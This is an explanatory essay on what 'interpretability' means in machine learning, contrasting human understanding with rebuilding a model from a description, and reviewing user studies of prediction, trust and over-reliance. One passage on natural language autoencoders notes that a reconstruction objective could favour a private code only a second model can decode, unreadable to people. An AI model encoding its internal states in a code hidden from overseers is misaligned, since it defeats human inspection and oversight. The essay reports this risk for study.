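# What interpretability means: human understanding or rebuilding a model from a description

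## The question and the two kinds of answer

Interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that studies how people can find out what a trained model does and why. The word also refers to a property that these researchers want models to have, but they have never agreed on how to define it. One kind of answer is that a model is interpretable if the people who use, inspect or regulate it can understand it. The other kind relies on a test that can run without people. A reader, which can be a machine, gets a short description of a model it has never seen, and the test measures how much of the model it can rebuild. A description can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, a machine may be able to rebuild a network from a text that means nothing to the doctor who has to act on the network's advice, and a doctor may be satisfied with an explanation that is false.

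### Networks, weights and activations

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ the prediction. A procedure called training sets the parameters from past data. They say a neural network differs from Newton's law of gravitation only in size, the form of the function and practical detail. Newton's law also has a free constant, whose value had to be measured.

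Most of the parameters in a neural network are weights. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so a unit with two inputs computes $\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$, where $b$ is another parameter, called the bias. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it holds while the network processes one input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. The numbers in the last layer are the output, for instance a probability for each possible diagnosis. Training usually starts from random weights, then repeatedly compares the outputs with the desired ones and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

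A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It produces passages by adding each prediction to the text and then predicting what comes next. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read and edit files, run programs and see the results, so it can improve code over many rounds.

A person who has a network's files has its weights and its architecture (the plan of layers and connections). Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that these together determine what the network will do on every possible input. But nobody can understand the weights by reading them. Training adjusts the weights to lower an error, and nothing in the procedure requires any of them to stand for something a person has a word for. Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025), in *Weight Space Representation Learning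 with Neural Fields*, describe the traditional view of weights as "opaque byproducts of optimization".

Activations are hardly easier to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises a widely used hypothesis about why: a language model represents more features (a topic, a named person, a grammatical pattern) than a layer has units, so the features overlap and each unit helps represent many of them.

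Even a single, clearly labeled weight can mislead. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Reading that weight as the effect of vaccination would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

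### A word without an agreed meaning

Lipton's essay is the usual starting point for the dispute. He noticed that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded that it was ill-defined and that authors were using it for several ideas.

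He sorted those ideas under two heads. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he distinguished three levels of it:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take in the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to a prediction.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as when a node in a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
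- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation covers what people can learn from a model without following its workings, such as a sentence justifying its output, a picture of which pixels mattered, or a list of similar past cases. People are interpretable only in this way, because nobody can follow each step in a colleague's brain. The process by which the colleague explains a decision may also be separate from the one that produced it.

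A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so the distinction contradicted the common belief that simple types of model are interpretable and neural networks are not. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three levels and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. Experimenters now mostly use his term "simulatability" more loosely, to mean how well a reader can predict a model's outputs from an explanation of it, whether or not the reader could carry out the calculation.

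In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They conceded that this leaves "explain" undefined. They focused mainly on how to test for this ability, and described three kinds of evaluation.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task. If the model is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose with it, and the researcher counts errors caught or facts discovered. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.
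- *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task, so that lay volunteers can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change in the input to get a different output.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. A formal property, such as the sparsity of a model or the depth of a decision tree, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

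Doshi-Velez and Kim thought evaluation without people was most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the property in question. They also allowed it when a method was immature or experiments with people would be unethical. A rebuild test in which a machine does the rebuilding is this kind of evaluation, so the validation requirement applies to it too.

The related term "explainability" adds to the confusion. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, report that there is no consensus on how it differs from interpretability, and they use the two terms interchangeably. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: interpretable models are explainable by default, explainable models are interpretable by default, or the two terms mean the same thing.

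Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, distinguish interpretability from explainability. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and means that a scientist can identify what the function, or part of it, computes, or at least approximate how its outputs depend on its inputs. Explainability concerns scientific content, and means that a scientist can connect what the model has learned to existing knowledge of the field. Newton's law would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. On their view, explainability requires at least some interpretability, because a scientist must identify a structure before connecting it to physics.

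*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), which appeared a month later, distinguishes the terms differently. It defines interpretability as human understanding of the inner mechanics, and explainability as justifying an output after the fact. A system that gives a fluent reason for every verdict while its workings remain a mystery is explainable in this paper's sense but not in the physicists'. The dispute in what follows is over the word "interpretability", and claims about it mean little without a stated definition. Lipton asked for such definitions in 2016.

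### The two definitions

The human-centred definition is this: *a model is interpretable to the extent that given people can understand it, trust it to the right degree and find its faults.*

The definition by reconstructability is this: *a model is interpretable to the extent that a reader who has only a description of it can rebuild the model, its behaviour or its internal state.*

The words "given people" matter because an engineer and a loan applicant bring different knowledge to the same model, so it can be interpretable for one and not for the other. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, and adds that "meaningful" depends on the person's task and background. Miller's 2019 definition, which *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) discusses, also includes an observer, who must understand the cause of a decision. *Scaling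 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats interpretability as an interface through which a person can inspect a model's behaviour and act on it. The main argument for keeping people in the definition, made by Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues in *XALIGN* (2026), is that good technical scores don't establish that an explanation is useful to the person reading it. An explanation can be faithful to a flawed model, or perfectly stable and uninformative.

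The idea of reconstructability comes from information theory. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats an explanation as a message. A sender transmits a code and a decoder, and a receiver uses them to rebuild a network's activations. The explanation's length is the number of bits sent, and the best explanation is the shortest one that keeps the rebuilding error below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. Gambhir and colleagues more loosely compare interpretability to description length, which is roughly the size of the shortest complete recipe for an object. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) have since tried the idea in ordinary language. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, they checked whether a language model could rebuild a network from a description of at most 200 words. They used this as one test of interpretability alongside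 audits, and did not propose it as the definition.

If the reader in the second definition is a person, the two definitions overlap heavily, because someone who can rebuild a model from a page of text has surely understood something about it. The definitions diverge when the reader is a machine, especially when the text that works best for the machine is text a person couldn't use.

### Meaning, measure and purpose

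Much of the disagreement about interpretability comes from treating three questions as one: what the word means, how to measure the property, and what people want it for.

Purpose is the easiest to overlook. Lipton listed trust, the discovery of causes, transfer to new situations, information for human decision-makers, and fairness. He thought people ask for interpretability in all these cases because the score a model was trained on leaves out something they care about. His example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was accurate for the data, since asthmatics died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this sort of gap incompleteness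 and distinguish it from uncertainty, which statistics can handle. They see no need for explanation where there is no such gap, as when machines sort mail by postal code.

The right measurement depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants its staff to catch the asthma error has to test whether they do. A neuroscientist who wants a compact hypothesis about the visual cortex might reasonably care more about whether a colleague could rebuild the model from a one-paragraph description.

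A measure of interpretability can be good without being a definition. Suppose experiments showed that doctors follow decision trees well up to a depth of four and badly beyond it. Depth would then be a useful measure, easy to compute and backed by evidence. But if interpretability were defined as a depth of four or less, a shallow tree with inputs named "variable 17" and "variable 203" would count as interpretable even though no doctor could understand it, and no experiment could show that the definition was wrong. If depth is only a measure, the same tree is a counterexample, and researchers can learn from it where the measure fails.

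Work on formal criteria tends to distinguish human understanding from a description that can be used to rebuild the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that looks for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on a given input, but calls their length "merely a proxy measure" for the real target, a short description of the computation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls it an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable, and states its problem in terms of a model $f$ and a target entity $h$ who has to interpret it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) splits the length of an explanation into a part that depends only on the model and a part that varies with the interpreter's concepts. It therefore seems hard to define interpretability, even mathematically, without referring to an interpreter.

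### Language models on both sides of the explanation

Ten years ago the choice between the definitions made little practical difference, because people wrote and read most explanations. Now language models increasingly do both. Mumuni and Mumuni's survey has a section on methods in which language models explain other models. In Mehta and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent wrote the networks, a language model audited them and described the best ones, and a fresh session of the same model rebuilt those from the descriptions. All the work in the paper, including its studies of brain recordings, cost about $17,500 at list prices.

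Studies with people don't scale like that. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that many regard them as the gold standard, but that they are costly, prone to bias and difficult to compare with one another. A researcher who can get a score from a language model overnight will be tempted to skip the human study, and would then lack evidence that the score tracks what people would recognise as understanding.

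An automatic score can also serve as a training signal, and training will favour whatever raises it. Doshi-Velez and Kim remarked that once researchers have formalised a proxy, what remains is "squarely an optimization problem". Natural language autoencoders are already trained this way. In each, one language model turns an activation into text and a second turns the text back into an activation. Developers train both to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Šekrst and Geld stress that this objective does not require the text to be readable or true. A private code that only the second model could decipher would score just as well. To keep the text in English, the developers start the training from ordinary written summaries and penalise drift away from that style. They report that no private code has appeared so far.

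Human judgement is open to the same pressure. Lipton warned that explanations optimised to satisfy people can be plausible but misleading, and compared them to college admissions, where terms like "leadership" and "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A language model differs from human judges mostly in speed, since it can supply the score that a training run needs at every step and a panel of doctors can't.

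## Understanding: whether people can predict and explain what a model does

The human-centred definition has three parts: understanding a model, trusting it to the right degree and finding its faults. Understanding is probably the easiest of these to test, but researchers first have to say what a person who understands a model can do that others can't. They have proposed several abilities, and people turn out to have some of them without the others.

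Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input, often with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. *Counterfactual simulation* involves a change to the input. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), users choose an attribute to change so that the AI's prediction changes. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) made the change for participants and asked what the model would now output, because this is easier to run at scale.

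Explaining what a model does is a separate ability from predicting it. Someone who understands a model might be able to say why it gave one output and not another, or to put its rule into words. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, lists the kinds of question that explanations address, including "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to". People also report feeling that they have understood, but this feeling is not an ability and needs to be measured separately.

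### What people want from an explanation

In one sense a network's weights and architecture already explain each of its outputs perfectly, since they include every cause inside the model and nothing false. Yet nobody would accept them as an explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a good account of why. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew out findings that he believed most AI researchers were unaware of. (A journal published the survey in 2019.)

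His main finding is that explanations are *contrastive*. A person who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Suppose an online shop uses a model to detect fake reviews, and the model rejects a customer's review of a kettle. She wants to know why it rejected hers and kept the similar one below it. The answer might be that only the other review describes using the kettle. The model's calculation also used the many things the two reviews have in common, but she didn't ask about those. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, presents this as an advantage for AI researchers, because answering a contrastive question requires understanding only the difference between two cases, not all the causes of either.

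Explanations are also *selective*. People rarely expect a complete cause, and they are good at picking one or two causes from a very large number, though cognitive biases influence the choice. Explanations are *social* too, because the explainer fits them to what he thinks the listener already believes. Miller adds that causes explain better than probabilities do. If the shop told the customer that most reviews like hers are fake, she would reasonably want to know what "like hers" means.

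A complete account therefore fails her because most of it covers things she already knows or doesn't care about, which makes the one difference she asked about hard to find. But Miller's survey is mainly about everyday explanations of particular events, which limits how far it applies to prediction. The customer's answer explains one decision and may not help her predict the model's next one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2013 experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied how complete the explanations of a recommender system were, and found that completeness was important for building an accurate picture of how the system worked. So the best explanation of a single output may do little to help people understand the model as a whole.

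### One model, three readers

*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) frames Miller's social property as the question of how to shape an explanation for the person who will receive it. The fake-review detector shows why this question has no single answer.

A common way to explain a text classifier is to highlight the words that most affected its decision. The developer of a fake-review detector may find this very useful. If a brand name is often highlighted, she can suspect that the training data contained too many fake reviews of that brand. A fraud investigator who knows the subject but not the software wants to know whether the model picks up signs of fraud that he would recognise. A customer whose review was flagged wants to know what was wrong with it and perhaps how to rewrite it.

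In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people like the customer about how they judge reviews. They described criteria such as first-hand detail, a coherent story, plausible emotion and the reviewer's motive, and rarely mentioned single words. Genuine and fake reviews also use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words tend to reflect statistical correlations that the model has learned but that mean little to a customer. The highlighting can therefore be accurate about the model without helping the customer understand its decision.

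Experimenters choose participants who can follow the explanations being tested. Hase and Bansal accepted only students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because their explanations relied on conditional probabilities. Results from such a group don't carry over to customers of an online shop. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that domain experts can't understand some explanations that interpretability researchers can, and vice versa.

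A recent definition makes the reader part of the concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, says that interpretability "describes the interface between a model and a human". For any output, a user should be able to answer three questions:

- What in the input mattered?
- What topics or ideas inside the model were responsible?
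- Which training data does the output resemble?

To make the question about ideas answerable, the company defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person reads. The description may not match everything the variable represents. If a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, the model's arithmetic is unaffected, but the label misleads anyone who relies on it. Something counts as a concept only if a domain expert could recognise it in a text, so the definition is based on the expert's understanding rather than the customer's.

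All three questions are about an output the model has already produced. Someone could answer them correctly for a hundred outputs and still be unable to predict what the model will do with the next input. The interface definition therefore complements prediction tests but can't replace them.

### Scoring understanding

Barez and colleagues define a measure for prediction tests that they call explanation utility:

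$$
U = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}
$$

The first term is the share of a model's outputs that people predict correctly with the explanation, and the second is the share they predict correctly without it. In an invented example, twenty people each predict 50 of a model's outputs without an explanation, and 620 of their 1,000 predictions are right. Another twenty people predict the same outputs with an explanation, and 740 of their 1,000 are right. The utility is $0.74 - 0.62 = 0.12$. The explanation removed 120 of 380 errors, a little under a third. The comparison is needed because the same score of 0.74 could also come from an unhelpful explanation. If people had scored 0.75 without it, its utility would be $-0.01$, and it would have made their predictions slightly worse.

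The subtraction only works if the test is sound, and Hase and Bansal identified several flaws in earlier tests. Some explanations include the model's output or its probability, so a person who sees the explanation of a test item can read the answer from it. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. People can also predict a model's output by knowing the subject. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the model and gives the true answer will score 90%. To remove this advantage, Hase and Bansal balanced the cases in which their models were right and wrong.

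They also required a prediction on every input. Otherwise an explanation that applies to very few cases could score very well, because people would answer only those. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) instead lets people skip questions. They judge whether the explanation logically implies an answer to a changed question, and set the question aside if it doesn't. The precision score is the share of the remaining questions on which their prediction matches the model's output. A separate generality score is meant to keep narrow explanations from being rated best. The first approach measures how much an explanation helps overall, while the second measures how far a person can rely on it where it applies. Reports of "simulatability" don't always make clear which of these was measured.

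Barez and colleagues also want to know whether different people take the same explanation to mean the same thing. They suggest measuring this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people read a description of one feature inside a language model and predict which of 100 sentences will activate it. They agree on 80. If each says "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50 by chance, on average, so $\kappa = (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. Low agreement suggests that the description is vague, but high agreement doesn't guarantee that the readers understood it, because both may have misread it in the same way.

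### What experiments with people have found

The early experiments used small, readable models. According to Lage and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2017 that people had more trouble predicting a house-price model's outputs when its explanation was longer or when they couldn't see inside it, even after seeing many examples.

Lage and colleagues studied what makes an explanation hard to use. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand, of the sort a machine learning system might produce, about which foods or medicines to recommend to aliens. They chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and made each question about a different alien so that participants couldn't generalise from one to the next. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or said whether a change in the circumstances would change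 the recommendation. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and whether the rules named new concepts to stand for combinations of conditions. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, for both foods and medicines and on all the tasks. A new term can shorten a text, but the reader has to hold one more idea in mind, so length alone is a poor guide to how hard an explanation is for people.

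Hase and Bansal tested methods that explain neural networks. Their 32 students gave more than 2,100 responses about two networks, one that judged whether movie reviews were positive and one that predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. Without explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time on the reviews and 70.7% on the income data.

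Five methods of explanation mostly failed to improve on this. LIME, which approximates a network near one input with a weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points (with a 95% margin of 8.8) but by only one point on the reviews. A method that shows the most similar typical case raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points (margin 8.6), but accuracy on forward questions was 2.6 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Lists of if-then rules, step-by-step edits that flip the prediction, and a combination of all the methods produced no clear gain. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and two were significant at the usual 5% level. We would expect one by chance even if no method worked, so the evidence that these explanations helped is weak.

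More recently, *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of individual features inside GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. An AI model usually writes such descriptions in plain English, but the researchers had it use a small formal language instead. A pattern in this language might be the category "time" followed by the exact string "p.m.". The researchers gave descriptions of 12 features to 24 AI experts from their own institution, who wrote three phrases that should activate a given feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. The test is demanding because writing a good near miss requires knowing where the feature stops responding.

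The experts did as well or better with the formal patterns on 9 of the 12 features. Extra detail in the plain English descriptions sometimes misled them. One feature responded to variants of "expected to", but its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. As a near miss, one participant wrote a sentence that used the phrase without indicating anticipation, and it activated the feature strongly. The English worked better for another feature, whose pattern consisted only of the category "days of the week". Many people given the pattern wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The wordier English led them to write full sentences, which activated it much more. The study compares the two kinds of description on features that both described accurately. Nobody wrote phrases without a description, so the study doesn't measure the utility of either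 kind.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful, meaning truer to what the model computes. Much of the automatic scoring of explanations relies on this assumption. They recruited 200 graduates online and showed them curves with a heat map marking the part that an AI had supposedly used to sort each curve into class A or B. There was no real AI; the researchers had hidden a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) in a randomly wandering line, so they knew the true rule and could make the heat map wrong by an exact amount. The heat map covered the right region completely for one group and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it, where guessing would give an accuracy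 of 0.5.

| Overlap of heat map with true region | Mean accuracy | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell clearly between full overlap and 70%, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, so a method that improved its faithfulness from 55% to 70% would score better on an automatic metric, but its users would predict no better than before. Baer and colleagues had no group without a heat map, so they can't report a utility. If unaided people had scored near 0.5, which seems likely because the line was full of similar peaks and valleys, the utility of a perfect heat map would be about 0.19.

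With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. Of those 23, only 12 could state the rule afterwards. Nine described a wrong one, such as an overall trend, and two described none. These 11 may have learned to use the heat map without working out the rule, or they may have known it but been unable to put it into words. Conversely, with 85% overlap, 17 people stated the rule correctly but only 8 of them predicted well. Researchers would therefore have credited some people with an understanding they couldn't express if they had used only a prediction test, and missed those people if they had used only an interview.

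In the newest work, the explanations often come from the model itself. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes/no questions with the answers given by GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI. The volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of each question, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634. These results hardly support the abstract's description of the improvement as consistent. The gain was largest, at 0.06, when the change added background facts, and two of the seven kinds of change produced no gain or a slight loss. With a hundred questions of each kind, an overall gain of 0.02 could be luck. Language models doing the same task gained much more from the explanations.

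The volunteers' comments suggest why. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question, but not when the change concerned something it never mentioned. Sometimes a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer led a volunteer to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

### The feeling of having understood

Those volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5 after they read the explanations, but their accuracy barely changed. The study would have looked like a success if it had only asked them whether the explanations helped.

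Other experiments show a similar gap between people's ratings and their predictions. The students in Hase and Bansal's study gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, but these explanations didn't clearly improve their predictions, and ratings didn't indicate which explanations would help with counterfactual questions. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of the people with fully correct heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, though these groups predicted little better than chance. Among people with correct heat maps, ratings tracked accuracy to some extent for those who predicted well. Those who predicted badly didn't notice that they hadn't understood, and the correlation between their ratings and accuracy was close to zero.

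This affects how to read studies that rely on ratings. After their interviews, Naveed and colleagues had a language model explain the fake-review detector's verdicts using the cues that people said they used. They then asked 166 people to compare these texts with highlighted words. The texts scored higher on measures such as understandability, satisfaction and perceived trust, which is good evidence that people prefer them. But an explanation written around the reader's own way of judging reviews is likely to feel understandable whether or not the detector works that way. Researchers could distinguish these cases by testing whether people can predict the detector's verdicts, but not from ratings alone.

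### How rarely researchers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the explainable AI papers that report an evaluation with people. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable or interpretable AI. They then searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation", "user test" or "end-user interview", which left 253. Three people scored each of these. Sixteen were off topic, 109 reported no evaluation with people, and 128 did. The paper's main figure is 128 out of 18,254, or 0.7%.

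That figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers and counted all the others as having no human study. Their search terms paired "human" or "user" with words like "experiment", "test" and "feedback" but not with "study", so they would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". They argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five evaluated with users. The samples differ, and the true share may lie somewhere between these numbers, but both suggest that testing with people is uncommon.

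The existing studies also have quality problems. Suh and colleagues read the 128 papers and found that 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the method was meant for. Often researchers only asked people whether they found the method explainable, which measures little more than whether people feel they understand.

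### Are tests with people too subjective?

Researchers who prefer automatic tests can object that studies with people are slow, expensive and subjective, and that their results depend on the participants' expertise. Barez and colleagues concede this, even though human interpretability is one of the five dimensions in their framework for evaluating explanations.

The charge of subjectivity is fair for ratings but much weaker for prediction, because the model's output is on record and a participant's guess either matches it or doesn't. Some judgement remains. When Baer and colleagues sorted people's descriptions of the rule into right, wrong and none, two coders initially agreed on 173 of 200, a kappa of 0.745, and settled the rest by discussion. The choice of test questions matters even more. In Hong and Roth's study, accuracy without any explanation ranged from 0.36 to 0.82 depending on how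 they had changed the questions, so a researcher could make a model look predictable or unpredictable by choosing which questions to ask. Objective scoring doesn't prevent this, but committing to the questions and the analysis before collecting data helps. Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

The cost of a study depends on who takes part. Baer and colleagues paid each of their 200 participants £3 for a session that typically lasted 12 minutes. The total was about £600, which most research groups can afford. Doctors or fraud investigators cost far more and are hard to recruit in large numbers, so the objection still applies to studies with experts.

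Results also depend on which group of users was tested, and a better test wouldn't remove that dependence because it is part of what understanding is. If a model is interpretable only for given people, a result from statistics students applies only to statistics students, and whoever reports it should say so. Even specifying the group may be too coarse. Baer and colleagues' participants all had degrees, and those in the best condition had the same instructions and the same flawless heat maps, yet the AI became predictable for 23 of them and stayed more or less opaque to the other 28.

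## Trust and debugging: whether people rely on a model rightly and find its faults

A person who can predict a model's output still has to decide whether to rely on it. Prediction tests don't cover this decision, because participants score a point for matching the model's output even when that output is wrong. The other two parts of the human-centred definition, trusting a model to the right degree and finding its faults, both require comparing the model with the world.

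### Trust and what it should match

Trust is an attitude. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "psychological confidence in a system", which may rest on understanding but also on mere familiarity. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, namely how well it does the job someone wants it for. Reliance is appropriate when people's trust matches the model's trustworthiness in practice, so that they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these concepts, excludes lucky guesses from its definition by requiring that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

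A general level of trust can't achieve this, however well it matches the model's record. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor trusts it to that degree. If she can't tell when its advice is wrong and has no better source of advice, her best policy is to follow it every time, so she will accept all its errors. By the usual measures she relies on it far too much, even though her policy is reasonable. To do better, she needs information that varies from case to case, and many researchers hoped that explanations would provide it.

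Raising trust is therefore not a success in itself. It helps people who trust a good model too little, but harms people who already trust a bad one too much. Yet according to Afroogh and colleagues, trust was the central objective of the 2016 programme by the US defence research agency DARPA that established explainable AI as a field, and some studies still treat it as valuable in itself.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation to software for training models without programming, then surveyed ten novices and ten experts. The novices rated the explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy, and reported more trust than the experts, who were more critical of missing detail. The researchers think the answers suggest that explanations made people better at judging when to rely on the model. But they didn't test whether participants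 accepted its correct predictions more often than its incorrect ones, and they had no comparison group that saw no explanations. Novices are also badly placed to judge whether an explanation is accurate, so they could have given misleading explanations the same ratings.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A decision that a person makes with a model's advice has four possible outcomes. The table below shows how often each occurred, per 1,000 decisions, for one group in an experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). Participants judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. The group in the table saw the advice without any explanation.

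| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows | 508 | 141 |
| Person overrules | 242 | 109 |
| Total | 750 | 250 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they overrule:

$$
\text{over-reliance} = \frac{141}{250} \approx 0.56 \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{242}{750} \approx 0.32
$$

The group made the right decision $508 + 109 = 617$ times. If its members had accepted all the advice without looking at the cars, they would have been right 750 times, but their over-reliance would have been 100%. Accuracy is a poor measure of appropriate reliance when the model is better at the task than the people, because they can raise their accuracy just by agreeing with it more often.

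The rates also need a baseline. There were only two possible answers, so someone who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would have agreed with half of the wrong advice. An over-reliance of 56% is not much worse than that, and it doesn't mean that the advice misled people in 56% of those cases. Comparing how often people follow right and wrong advice is more informative. They followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, a difference of about 11 percentage points before rounding. The difference would be zero for the coin-tosser and 100 points for someone who followed all of the right advice and none of the wrong advice.

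### Better decisions or more agreement

Besides the overall advice, another group in the same experiment saw one verdict based only on the car's photographs and another based only on its specifications, with a written explanation for each of the three. This group made 669 right decisions per 1,000 instead of 617, an apparent success for transparency.

This gain arose mostly because participants became more willing to agree with advice that was usually right. Per 1,000 decisions, the better-informed group followed right advice 72 more times and caught wrong advice 20 fewer times. Under-reliance fell from 32% to 23%, but over-reliance rose from 56% to 64%. The gap between how often people followed right advice and wrong advice grew only from about 11 points to about 13. If the advice had been right only 40% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have gained 38 right decisions per 1,000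 and lost 48.

The written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overruled fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be chance. Mishra and colleagues had only 16 cars on which the advice was wrong, so they can't exclude a modest effect on this share, but nothing suggests that the explanations helped people catch errors.

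The separate verdicts had a more worrying effect. They changed people's behaviour only when the two agreed. In those cases, participants who saw them overruled 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for participants who didn't. People seem to have treated the agreement as independent confirmation, but both verdicts came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake. The researchers had also selected the cars so that the overall advice was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed than when they conflicted.

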